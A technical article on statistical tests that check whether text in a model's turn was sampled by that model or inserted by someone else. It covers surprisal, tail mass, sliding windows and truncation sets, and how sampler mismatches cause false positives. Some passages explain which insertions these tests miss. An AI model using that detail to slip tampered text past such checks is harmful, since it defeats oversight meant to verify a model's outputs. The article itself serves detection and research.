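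| One of 1,000 equally likely tokens | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| The alternative to a 0.999 favourite | 0.001 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 0.001 |
| A stray token from the long tail | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Two tokens that each have a probability of 0.001 have the same surprisal, but they can differ in tail mass, which is the total probability of all tokens no more likely than the one observed. A token with a tail mass of 1 raises no suspicion, while a tail mass of 0.001 means the model would produce a token that unlikely about once in 1,000 samples.

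Tail mass controls false positives, but it doesn't ensure that the test catches insertions, because a low tail mass isn't always evidence of one. If the 1,000 tokens had slightly different probabilities, the least likely would have a tail mass of about 0.001 even though it was almost as likely as the rest. The guarantee would still hold, since the sampler would draw that token only about once in a thousand draws. But someone who swapped one token for another at random would produce it about as often, so its appearance wouldn't be evidence of who chose it.

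### Testing every token in a turn

If a single failure on the tail-mass test rejects a turn of N tokens, the false-positive rate rises with the turn's length, as it does for a fixed threshold. The earlier formula, with α in place of q, gives an upper limit on this rate. It no longer requires independent positions, because the chance of a failure at each position is at most α, whatever tokens came before.

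A tester can keep the false-positive rate for the whole turn below f by setting α to f/N, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction. A 1% rate over 1,000 tokens requires a cut-off of one in 100,000. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule doesn't require the tester to know the shape of the tail or measure it on millions of tokens.

The correction makes the test much less sensitive. At a threshold of one in 100,000, it misses "wrong" and even the alternative to the 0.999 favourite. It would also miss 30 inserted tokens that each had a probability of 0.05, because a token's tail mass is never smaller than its own probability. The evidence against a fluent insertion is spread over many tokens, so a test has to add it up across them.

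### Averaging over a whole turn

The mean excess surprisal of a turn is its mean surprisal minus its mean entropy. The list of equally likely names has a mean excess surprisal of zero, although it would fail a 1-nat limit on mean surprisal at any length.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that as a text sampled from a model's own distribution grows longer, its mean surprisal converges to its mean entropy. The usual law of large numbers assumes independent draws, but each token depends heavily on the ones before it. The proof therefore uses each token's excess surprisal, which is its surprisal minus the entropy of the distribution it was drawn from. Given the earlier tokens, the next excess surprisal has an expected value of zero, so it is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

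When terms are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The proof assumes that every possible token has a probability above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰, which caps the variance at each position. The variance of the total therefore grows no faster than N. Taking the mean divides that variance by N², so the variance of the mean shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity falls far from its average, completes the proof.

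The theorem holds even if neither the mean surprisal nor the mean entropy converges. If a turn begins with arithmetic and ends in verse, its mean surprisal will rise along with its mean entropy. The theorem also applies to bad writing. Some of the longest texts in the paper's experiments were repetitive and ungrammatical, but their mean surprisal still tracked their mean entropy.

### What three standard deviations guarantee

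To turn the theorem into a test, a scorer needs to know how far apart the two means can drift in a text of ordinary length. Mudireddy and colleagues combine the standard deviations at the individual positions into one for the mean:

λ = √(Σ σ²)/N

By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the means differ by more than k × λ is then at most 1/k². The suggested limit of three standard deviations above the mean entropy therefore guarantees only that the test will reject at most one in nine of the model's own texts. Guaranteeing that it rejects at most 1% would require a limit of ten standard deviations.

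The one-in-nine bound holds when the choice of tokens doesn't affect the later standard deviations, but it could fail otherwise. Each sampled token can change how uncertain the model is later on, so λ is itself partly random. Mudireddy and colleagues handle this with an argument they call informal, which treats the tokens as independent draws from the distributions along the finished text.

The true rate is usually much lower than one in nine, though not always as low as a normal distribution would suggest. In a turn with 1,000 positions, each with a 0.999 favourite and one alternative, the model draws the alternative once on average. Four draws put the mean three standard deviations above its expected value. Four or more occur in 1.9% of genuine turns, compared with the 0.13% predicted by a normal distribution.

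Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove a bound that falls exponentially with length. It needs no floor on probabilities, because the sampler rarely draws the tokens with extreme surprisals. For a vocabulary of K tokens, and any distance d up to C nats, the chance that the mean excess surprisal is at least d away from zero is no more than

2 exp(−N d²/(2C²)), where C = (4√2/ln 2) × ln K

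With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, C is about 94. At a limit of 1 nat, the formula guarantees a 1% false-positive rate only for turns of about 94,000 tokens or more. For a 1,000-token turn, its bound on the false-positive rate is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Halving the limit quadruples the length required.

This bound covers only false positives, and it requires no assumption about who else might have written the text. To guarantee that the test also catches text the model didn't write, Radvand and colleagues have to assume that the text's mean surprisal differs from the model's mean entropy along it. The test would miss another writer's text if the two averages happened to match, however long the text was.

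### Tests on real text

Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts of 512 tokens with GPT-2, and of 1,024 and 10,240 tokens with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both models sampled from their 100 most likely tokens, and the scorer used the same truncated probabilities. In the runs the paper plots, the mean surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the mean entropy. Six of these runs used consecutive random seeds, which makes selective reporting less of a worry, but there are too few plots to establish a false-positive rate.

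They also used Llama to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 Pro. Both had a mean surprisal several standard deviations above the mean entropy. When one of these texts contained a token outside Llama's top 100, the scorer put it in place of the least likely of the 100. A stricter test could have rejected the text immediately, since Llama's sampler could never have drawn that token.

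Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were unusual in the other direction. Their mean surprisal was several standard deviations below the mean entropy, evidently because Llama had memorised them. In the *Alice* excerpt, the mean entropy was only 0.11 bits (about 0.08 nats).

A text can be too predictable to be a likely sample from the model, because sampling sometimes selects less likely tokens. If each of 1,000 positions has one token with probability 0.99 and one alternative, the model will choose the alternative about ten times on average. A text that always contains the more likely token has a mean surprisal 3.2 standard deviations below the mean entropy, and the model would produce it only about once in 23,000 samples. A test that rejects deviations in both directions can therefore flag a long memorised passage that an upper limit on mean surprisal would accept.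 It would also reject the model's own text if the sampler always chose the most likely token and the scorer didn't account for this.

Radvand and colleagues compared mean surprisal with mean excess surprisal on a larger scale. They took three kinds of human text, 500 of each, and had a model write a 300-token version of each text from its first 30 tokens. They set the limit for each score so that the test accepted at most 1% of the human texts as the model's. The table shows the share of the model's own texts that each test rejected. The paper uses the opposite convention, so its figures are converted here.

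| Model | News: mean surprisal | News: mean excess | Wikipedia: mean surprisal | Wikipedia: mean excess | Stories: mean surprisal | Stories: mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 3% | 99% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 98% | 0% | 95% | 8% | 54% | 1% |
| Qwen 32B | 1% | 0% | 99% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the entropy greatly improves results on Wikipedia text, where factual constraints can make a human's words as predictable as a model's. It doesn't improve results on Llama's stories, and the test still attributes more than a quarter of Qwen's own Wikipedia passages to someone else.

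In practice, the text can be much shorter than the exponential bound suggests. The researchers varied the number of tokens scored from 10 to 150, and performance usually came within two percentage points of its 150-token level somewhere between 30 and 150 tokens. News and stories typically needed 20 to 30 tokens, and Wikipedia text 50 to 100. However, after the opening, each text was written entirely by the model or entirely by a human, which made the task much easier than finding a short insertion.

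### An earlier use of the standardised score

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a well-known detector of machine-written text, uses nearly the same calculation. It subtracts the expected log-probability of a passage from its actual log-probability and divides by the standard deviation. When all the probabilities come from one model, this is the total excess surprisal divided by √(Σσ²), with the sign reversed. Because the detector standardises the passage as a whole rather than averaging the standardised scores of individual tokens, a single very predictable position can't contribute 31.6 standard deviations.

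The numerator adds two older detectors, log-probability and entropy. Across five open models, these had average AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.50 when used alone, while the combined and standardised score reached 0.99. Bao and colleagues were surprised that such a simple combination worked so well. Dividing by the standard deviation accounted for a relative improvement of about 10%.

The detector's thresholds don't carry over to an authorship test. Bao and colleagues report typical scores of about 3 for machine text and 0 for human text. But if a model samples directly from the distribution being scored, its own text should average about 0. The machine text that typically scored 3 was therefore more predictable than draws from the scoring distribution. That could happen if the sampler truncated the tail, or if a different model did the scoring. A threshold halfway between 0 and 3 would reject most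 of the text a model had sampled from its full distribution.

The calculation takes little compute if the scorer has the whole distribution at each position, because one pass of the model over the text gives the surprisals, entropies and standard deviations. Some companies don't provide these probabilities, but Radvand and colleagues show that a tester can estimate them by repeatedly sampling the next token, and that 1,000 samples per position usually work nearly as well as exact values. That many samples may be enough for an average over a passage, but they can't measure a tail mass of one in 100,000.

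### Short insertions and short windows

Averaging surprisal over a whole turn helps to avoid false positives because one very unlikely token barely changes the average. Suppose a turn has 1,000 tokens and surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats at each position. The standard deviation of the mean is then 0.8/√1,000, or about 0.025 nats, and the three-standard-deviation limit is about 0.076 nats. A token with an excess surprisal of 10 nats moves the mean by only 0.01 nats, well below the limit.

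The same leniency makes short insertions hard to detect. If someone adds 20 tokens with an excess surprisal of 3 nats each, those tokens contribute 60 nats in total and raise the mean by 0.06. That is below the limit, so the test will usually miss them. The insertion would have to be about 26 tokens long to cross the limit on its own.

Averaging over shorter windows makes the insertion visible again. In a window of 20 tokens, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.18 nats. If the window coincides with the insertion, the mean excess is about 3 nats, or nearly 17 standard deviations. Even when the window contains only half the insertion, the mean is more than eight standard deviations too high. The tester doesn't know where the insertion is, but can slide the window along one token at a time.

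That means testing 981 overlapping windows. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole turn at 1%, the Bonferroni correction allows each window a rate of about one in 100,000. If window averages followed a normal distribution, raising the limit from 3 to about 4.3 standard deviations would be enough, and the insertion would still stand out clearly.

Short windows, however, bring back the problem with the standardised score. In a window of 20 positions where the model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.999, drawing the alternative once produces a score of 6.9 standard deviations. About 2% of genuine windows contain such a draw. Over 1,000 such positions, 63% of genuine turns contain at least one, and the test would reject all of those turns. Here windows are no better than checking every token against a fixed threshold.

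A developer can set the limit without assuming a normal distribution by generating many genuine turns, recording the highest window score in each, and choosing a limit that only 1% of those scores exceed. This accounts for the overlap between windows and the lopsided distributions. It works as long as later turns come from the same sort of task and use the same sampler settings.

Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, tested a related method that uses sentences as windows. They computed each sentence's mean surprisal with GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi-2, then compared it with that of same-length sentences written by OpenAI's models. Each sentence's p-value was the share of comparison sentences with equal or higher mean surprisal. The method doesn't subtract entropy, so it relies on the comparison sentences as a baseline.

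To combine the results, they used a statistic called Higher Criticism. It sorts the n p-values and looks for a point where too many are small. If p(j) is the jth smallest, the statistic is the largest value of

√n × (j/n − p(j))/√((j/n)(1 − j/n))

The search covered only the smallest quarter of the p-values. This suits an article with a few foreign sentences, none extreme enough to stand out alone. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, works better for faint changes throughout a text.

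In simulations with a 5% false-positive rate, Higher Criticism had some power to detect edits in articles as short as 50 sentences when one sentence in ten was not written by the model. Kashtan and Kipnis left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because they carried too little information.

A person then edited 18 ChatGPT-written biographies, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. At the 5% level, the method with Phi-2 detected 12 of the edited versions but also flagged 3 of the 18 unedited ones, which are false positives. With GPT-2 it detected 6 and had no false positives. Eighteen biographies are too few to measure the rate of missed edits or false positives precisely.

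The Bonferroni correction detected none of the edits. The researchers had only about 100 comparison sentences for most sentence lengths, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. The correction multiplies each p-value by the number of sentences in the article, which was 50 or more, so no result could be significant. Tail mass has no such minimum, because the scorer calculates it from the model's probabilities instead of counting examples.

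### A related signal inside the model

Models also respond internally to excess surprisal. In the experiment where G. and Lindsey appended different tokens to the same text, they expressed the change in entropy relative to its starting value:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (s − H)/H + β

Here H is the entropy of the distribution the appended token came from, s is that token's surprisal, and H′ is the entropy at the next position. The slope a was similar for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in a chat, the same model on web text, and its base model on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in a chat. A token that is exactly as surprising as expected therefore leaves the entropy about the same on web text and lowers it in a chat.

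To test whether an internal representation of surprisal causes this effect, G. and Lindsey grouped tokens by surprisal and averaged the network's activations (its internal numerical states) within each group. They then pushed the activations towards one average or another, a technique called steering. Steering towards high surprisal raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and steering towards low surprisal reduced it. Steering with a representation of entropy barely changed the output. In a chat, steering across a range of 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats.

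The surprisal signal doesn't seem to determine the model's answers about authorship. G. and Lindsey found an intervention that reversed Llama's answer about whether its response had been prefilled. When they applied only the part of the intervention along the surprisal and entropy representations, the answer didn't change, but the rest reproduced the full effect.

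## When the scorer and the sampler disagree

The adjusted scores keep their promised error rates only if the scorer uses the distribution the sampler drew from. Let p′(v) be the chance that the sampler draws token v, and p(v) the probability the scorer gives it. The mean excess surprisal at a position is then

Σ (p′(v) − p(v)) × (−ln p(v))

When the sampler draws tokens from the scorer's distribution p, their expected surprisal under p equals the entropy of p. If the sampler draws unlikely tokens more often than p implies, the expected surprisal is higher than the entropy, and a surprisal-based test is more likely to attribute the model's own text to someone else.

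Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning have the same problem, because one program usually samples the answers and another recomputes their probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several causes, including truncation, altered tokens, numerical differences and outdated weights. Each of these can also mislead an authorship test.

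### An unknown temperature

Suppose that at every position only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 1.5, the odds in favour of the likely token fall from 9 to 1 to 9^(1/1.5), or about 4.3 to 1. The sampler therefore draws the unlikely token 18.8% of the time, while a scorer that assumes temperature 1 expects it 10% of the time. The mean excess surprisal per token is

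0.088 × 2.303 − 0.088 × 0.105 ≈ 0.19 nats

Under the scorer's probabilities, the surprisal of one token has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats, so the mean over N tokens has a standard deviation of 0.66/√N. At about 105 tokens, an error of 0.19 nats in the expected mean equals three standard deviations, and a test that rejects any turn above that limit rejects about half of the model's own turns. At 1,000 tokens, the same error is about nine standard deviations, and fewer than one in a million of the model's own turns pass.

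With the right temperature, the same test would reject only about 0.2% of genuine 1,000-token turns. Longer texts make a correct scorer more reliable because random variation averages out. A temperature error doesn't, so even a small one determines the result if the text is long enough.

| Sampling temperature | Unlikely token drawn | Mean excess when scored at 1 (nats) | Error after 1,000 tokens (standard deviations) | Tokens until the error reaches three standard deviations |
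|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | −0.19 | −9.3 | 105 |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | −0.13 | −6.2 | 240 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1.1 | 11.9% | +0.04 | +2.1 | 2,100 |
| 1.5 | 18.8% | +0.19 | +9.2 | 105 |

False positives can occur even when a model is nearly certain of each token. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, sampling at temperature 1.5 raises the mean surprisal by only 0.06 nats per token, but the standard deviation is also much smaller, so the mean is three standard errors too high after about 113 tokens. Tail mass also fails, because the unlikely token has a tail mass of 0.001 at temperature 1, but the sampler draws it about once in a hundred positions, ten times as often as the tail mass implies.

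Low temperatures cause the opposite error. At 0.5, the model's own text is too predictable, so a test with only an upper limit almost never rejects it, but the test also misses more insertions. In a correctly scored turn of 1,000 such tokens, an insertion reaches the limit if it contributes about 60 nats of excess surprisal. At temperature 0.5, the rest of the turn is about 190 nats below its expected total, so the insertion has to contribute roughly 250. A test that also rejects unusually predictable text would reject nearly every genuine turn of that length. Truncation that the scorer ignores has a similar effect. If the sampler removes the token with probability 0.1, the mean excess is −0.22 nats per token.

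A tester who doesn't know the temperature can estimate it more safely from other turns that the model is known to have written than from the turn being tested. Estimating it from the tested turn means finding the temperature at which the mean surprisal matches its expected value, so another author's text can pass as the model's own text at a higher temperature. In the two-token example, an author who chose the unlikely token 18.8% of the time would fit a temperature of 1.5 perfectly.

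### Repetition penalties and forced formats

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, to stop the text from repeating itself. A common version divides a positive raw score by the penalty. Suppose a character's name has already appeared and has a raw score of 20, while the only alternative, a new token, has a score of 17. The model gives the name a 95% probability and the alternative 5%. A penalty of 1.2 cuts the name's score to 16.7, so the sampler draws the alternative 58% of the time. A scorer that ignores the penalty assigns the alternative a surprisal of about 3 nats, at a position where the entropy is only 0.2 nats.

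The problem grows with the length of the text because more of the vocabulary has already appeared. The penalty depends only on the earlier tokens, so a scorer can reproduce it exactly if the person running the scorer knows the penalty setting and whether the prompt counts as earlier text.

Forced formats can produce even larger errors. If an application requires every reply to begin with a brace, the sampler draws the brace with probability 1. A chat model that usually begins with "Sure" might give the brace a probability of 0.001, which is a surprisal of 6.9 nats. This high surprisal isn't evidence of tampering, because every reply from the application starts with a brace.

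The remedy is to leave forced tokens out of the score and, where the format allows several options, rescale the probabilities over those options. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) does both when training a dialogue model, excluding forced formatting tokens and computing each label's probability within the fixed set the model has to choose from.

### Detectors of machine text under 37 sampler settings

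Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested how much sampler settings affect outside detectors, which try to distinguish machine text from human text. For each of 2,000 human-written English texts from 11 domains, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B wrote a counterpart of up to 512 tokens under each of 37 sampler configurations. One configuration was plain sampling at temperature 1, and the other 36 used six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, nucleus sampling and two further truncation rules.

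Two of the detectors rely on surprisal. Fast-DetectGPT standardises a passage's excess surprisal, as described earlier. Binoculars divides the text's surprisal under one model by the expected surprisal, under that same model, of tokens drawn from a second model. Both detectors used Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version, so they had the generating model's weights but not the sampler's settings. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

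| Sampler setting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Repetition penalty 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Repetition penalty 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Nucleus at 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Top-k with k = 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

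Between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.1, Binoculars goes from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. An AUROC of 0.02 means that the scores still separate the two kinds of text, but the model's texts score as more human than the human ones. Any threshold that classifies at least half of the human texts as human would also classify at least 96% of the model's texts as human.

Repetition penalties affect the two detectors differently. Even at a mild penalty of 1.05, Binoculars again reverses the usual order, scoring machine texts higher than human ones. Dubois and colleagues note that a second cutoff for very high scores could fix this. At the same penalty, Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and machine texts overlap almost completely, so no choice of cutoffs would help much.

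The worst temperatures also produce text that few people would want. At a temperature of 1.1, the mean perplexity was 612, compared with 14 for the human texts, and higher temperatures often produced nonsense. A penalty of 1.05 raised perplexity to 108.

Dubois and colleagues also tried scoring with an average of the distributions from all 37 settings. This helped slightly in most cases, but both detectors still did poorly at high temperatures or with repetition penalties. A classifier trained on examples from every setting did much better, with at least 95% accuracy on each. But when they replaced the human texts with news articles from another source, its average accuracy fell to 72%, mainly because it labeled human writing as machine-generated.

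The errors go in the same direction when a model scores its own text. High temperatures and repetition penalties give genuine text higher surprisal, so a test with a limit tuned on ordinary settings will reject it. The AUROC figures don't apply to that case, partly because Dubois and colleagues removed the prompts, which a model judging its own turn would normally have. Each detector also compares two models, and did worse where those models disagreed more about the text (the correlations with AUROC were −0.85 and −0.90). A test that uses only the generating model avoids that source of error. All of these scores are computed by a program, and they needn't match what a model answers when asked about high-temperature text.

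### Missing or altered context

The probability a model gives a token depends on all the text before it, some of which may be gone when the scorer runs. An application may leave out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), delete hidden reasoning, or replace old messages with a summary. The resulting error can be severe. Ardoin and colleagues could no longer use perplexity to identify a model's own summaries when they removed the prompt.

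The effect of missing context depends on what the scorer predicts without it. Suppose a model works through a puzzle in hidden reasoning and answers "17". Without that reasoning, the scorer might assign a probability of 0.98 to the more obvious answer, "18", and only 0.02 to "17", which gives the model's answer an excess surprisal of 3.8 nats. If the scorer instead assigns equal probability to a hundred numbers, including 17, the excess is zero, as it was for the hundred first names. Missing context therefore leads to false positives mainly when the scorer assigns a high probability to something the model didn't write.

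Sometimes the visible text compensates for context the scorer lacks. If a system prompt requires answers in French, the first French word may look very unlikely to a scorer without that prompt, but the next words look normal because the reply is already in French. The effect can last longer when the scorer has only a summary of earlier messages. If the summary omits a long file name that the model later copies, the name may score as a string of improbable tokens, although copying it was almost certain when the model wrote it.

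Agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools, are especially prone to this. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a computer terminal on tasks that could take more than 300 tool calls. Before each turn, the surrounding software used a template to rebuild the whole conversation from saved text. The template removed any reasoning that came before the latest user message, and the software sent every tool result as a user message, so the rebuilt conversation no longer contained the full context in which the model had written its earlier turns.

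### The same text as different tokens

Saving a reply as text and tokenizing it again can also change its tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, always divides the same text the same way, but as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, many other token sequences produce identical text. A model might write "unlikely" as "un" followed by "likely", while the tokenizer encodes the word as one token. The scorer then assigns a probability to a token the sampler never drew. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models can generate such non-standard sequences even though their training text contains none.

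For ordinary text, the resulting error is probably small. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the standard token sequence is usually the most likely one and accounts for nearly all of a text's probability. Converting an unusual sequence to the standard one will therefore often lower its surprisal, which doesn't cause a false positive in a test that flags only text with surprisal above a limit.

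Formatting changes are more dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that parsing a tool call and writing it out again could change its spacing and tokens. If a model consistently writes compact code and the software adds a space after every colon, each added space may be improbable under the model. A changed token also alters the context for every later position. The test may then correctly detect the changed tokens but wrongly attribute the content to someone else.

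The solution is to store the sampled token IDs and give those to the scorer. Yang and colleagues did this during training, so they scored exactly the tokens the model had sampled.

### The same tokens on different software

Even with the right tokens and settings, two programs rarely compute exactly the same probabilities. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. The order depends on the software, the hardware and how many other requests the machine is processing.

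Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times each alongside other requests, using four open models on four types of processor. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Small changes near 0 can still matter to a surprisal test, because the change in surprisal depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 adds 0.7 nats. Fu and colleagues also found that the raw scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens.

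The number format also affects how much token probabilities vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two common 16-bit formats on competition maths problems. The top token's probability had an average standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.005 in BF16 and less than 0.001 in FP16, which keeps more digits.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between two programs running identical weights, using about 12 million sampled tokens from each of two Qwen models. One model was dense, meaning every token passes through all its parameters. The other was a mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few sub-networks for each token at every layer. A tiny rounding difference can change the router's selection and send the token through different parameters. The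 two programs selected different sub-networks in at least one of the 24 layers at 92% of the positions checked.

They measured the gap as a difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For an unlikely token, this is nearly the same as the difference in surprisal, but for a nearly certain token, the same gap hardly changes the surprisal. One token in a thousand had a gap of more than 0.69 in the dense model and more than 2.04 in the mixture of experts, and a gap of 2.04 multiplies or divides the odds by nearly eight. The largest gap was 2.1 in the dense model and 19.4 in the mixture of experts. If it lowered the scorer's probability, a gap of 19.4 would turn an even chance into about four in a billion, and any test of single tokens would reject the turn.

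Averages are much less sensitive. Yang and colleagues, who also used a mixture of experts, measured a log-probability gap of 0.021 per token between the program that sampled and the one that recomputed. They cut it to 0.013 by preserving the tokens and reusing the sampler's choices of sub-network. If surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats per token, an error of 0.021 nats takes about 13,000 tokens to reach three standard deviations of the average, even if it always has the same sign. An ordinary chat reply is far shorter, but an agent's turns can add up to that length.

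*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removed the gap altogether by using the same model code in both programs and fixing the order of the arithmetic, though this reduced speed.

Matching the software doesn't help if the weights have changed, for example because the developer updated the model after it wrote the text. To separate the two problems, Li and colleagues score each token a third time, using the old weights in the scorer's software. The difference between this score and the sampler's is numerical error, and the difference between this score and the updated model's comes from the update. During their training runs, the numerical error stayed roughly constant while the difference due to outdated weights grew.

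### Tokens the sampler could not have drawn

Truncation allows a much more conclusive test. A sampler that keeps only the ten most likely tokens can't draw the eleventh. If the scorer has the exact set of permitted tokens at each step, a single token outside that set proves that the sampler didn't produce the text as it stands, and the test never rejects a genuine turn.

Human writers often use tokens outside a model's permitted set. Garcés Arias and colleagues calculated how many tokens in human-written text fell outside these sets for five open models.

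| Truncation rule | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Nucleus at 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Nucleus at 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

A single token inserted by a human has, on average, a 4% chance of being forbidden under nucleus sampling at 0.95, and an 8% chance at 0.9. If positions were independent, a 50-token insertion would have an 86% chance of containing at least one forbidden token at 0.95, and a 98% chance at 0.9. The true figures may be lower, because forbidden tokens can cluster. The chance also depends on the kind of word. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, 42% of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, fell outside the allowed set at k = 10, compared with 12% of tokens in function words such as "the".

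The test depends on the scorer correctly reconstructing the set of tokens the sampler could choose from, and small numerical differences can change that set. Suppose a sampler uses nucleus sampling at 0.9, and its top three tokens have a total probability of 0.8995. It has to include the fourth token, which has a probability of 0.05, and it will draw that token about one time in 19. If the scorer computes a total of 0.9005 for the same three tokens, it excludes the fourth, and the test would wrongly treat that token's appearance as proof of tampering.

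Yu and colleagues recorded the 256 most likely tokens from each of their two programs. On average, the two lists shared 99.1% of their tokens for the dense model and 94.9% for the mixture of experts, where about 13 of the 256 tokens differed. Most tokens near the edge of a set this large are improbable, so the sampler rarely draws them. But the hard test rejects a whole turn for one forbidden token. If one genuine token in 10,000 falls on the wrong side of the boundary, the test rejects 9.5% of the model's own 1,000-token turns.

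The risk is easiest to see when the model can choose only its top token. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers" this way. When a second program ran the same weights over the sentence, its top prediction after "states" was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%. A test that allowed only top predictions would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't have written "that".

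Mistaken settings create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the sampler uses a nucleus of 0.95 and the scorer assumes 0.9. At a position with 1,000 equally likely tokens, the sampler keeps 950 and the scorer permits 900, so the scorer treats about one genuine draw in 19 as impossible. Knowing the advertised setting may not be enough. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that a software library's defaults can truncate further. The scorer then permits too many tokens, and the test misses insertions instead of rejecting genuine text.

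Developers can save the set of tokens the sampler can choose from when it runs, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, describes doing this during reinforcement learning so that the training program applied the same truncation as the sampler. If nobody saved the set, a tester can leave a margin, such as by rejecting only tokens outside a 0.95 nucleus when the sampler used 0.9. This protects the model's own tokens near the boundary, but it also halves the share of human tokens that the test can catch, based on the figures in the table.

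### When the sampler itself is faulty

Sometimes a model's service produces text that a correct scorer would not attribute to the model. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonsensical text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the fault to the step that selects tokens. An update had introduced a bug, and low-level programs returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors. About seven and a half hours after first posting that it was investigating, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was operating normally.

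A surprisal test run later on a correctly working machine would almost certainly have flagged the worst of these replies as text the model didn't write. They weren't plausible samples from the model as OpenAI intended it to run, but no one had inserted them.

Probabilities saved during generation might have helped if the faulty programs computed the wrong probabilities and the sampler drew from them correctly. The saved values would then show ordinary surprisals for text that looks very improbable when rescored. If the probabilities were right and only the draw went wrong, the saved values would look as suspicious as the rescored ones. OpenAI's brief description fits either case.

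## How often models disown text they wrote

The false positives discussed so far come from programs that use a model's probabilities. People can also ask a chatbot whether it wrote something, and its answer can be wrong for reasons unrelated to probability. Researchers have measured false-positive rates from 0% to more than 80%, depending on the model, the question and the kind of text.

### One-sentence summaries at different temperatures

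The closest to a direct test is an experiment by G. on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model read a one-sentence summary and had to say who wrote it, answering "Me" or "Someone else". G. recorded the probability it gave to "Me", using about 30 summaries per condition. For summaries the model had written at temperatures up to 1, that probability averaged between 0.85 and 0.88. If the model drew its answers from those probabilities, its false-positive rate would be 12% to 15%. For summaries it had written at temperatures of 2.5 and above, the probability of "Me" fell sharply.

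In a separate set of 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. But it labeled summaries by the base version of Llama, a closely related model, as its own about as readily as those it had written.

The experiment could hardly have detected any harm from unlikely tokens, so the steady result up to temperature 1 is weak evidence that they do none. Suppose a summary has 30 tokens and 0.2% of tokens are surprising for their position, the median that Lou and colleagues found in small models working on maths. Only about two summaries in 30 would contain such a token. Even if the model had disowned both with certainty, the average would have fallen by only about 0.06. The sample is also too small to reveal a difference of that size. If the model had answered yes or no for each summary and claimed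 26 of the 30 as its own, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate from about 5% to 30%.

The collapse at high temperatures is consistent with models using surprisal as a cue. But text sampled at a temperature of 2.5 is usually incoherent as well as improbable, and a model could disown it for either reason. G. also put each summary in the user's message, so the results may differ for text in the assistant turn.

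### The same model in another voice

G. also had Llama write summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, by starting the conversation with an instruction such as "You are pirate". The model then judged whether it had written each summary, this time without the instruction. On average, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

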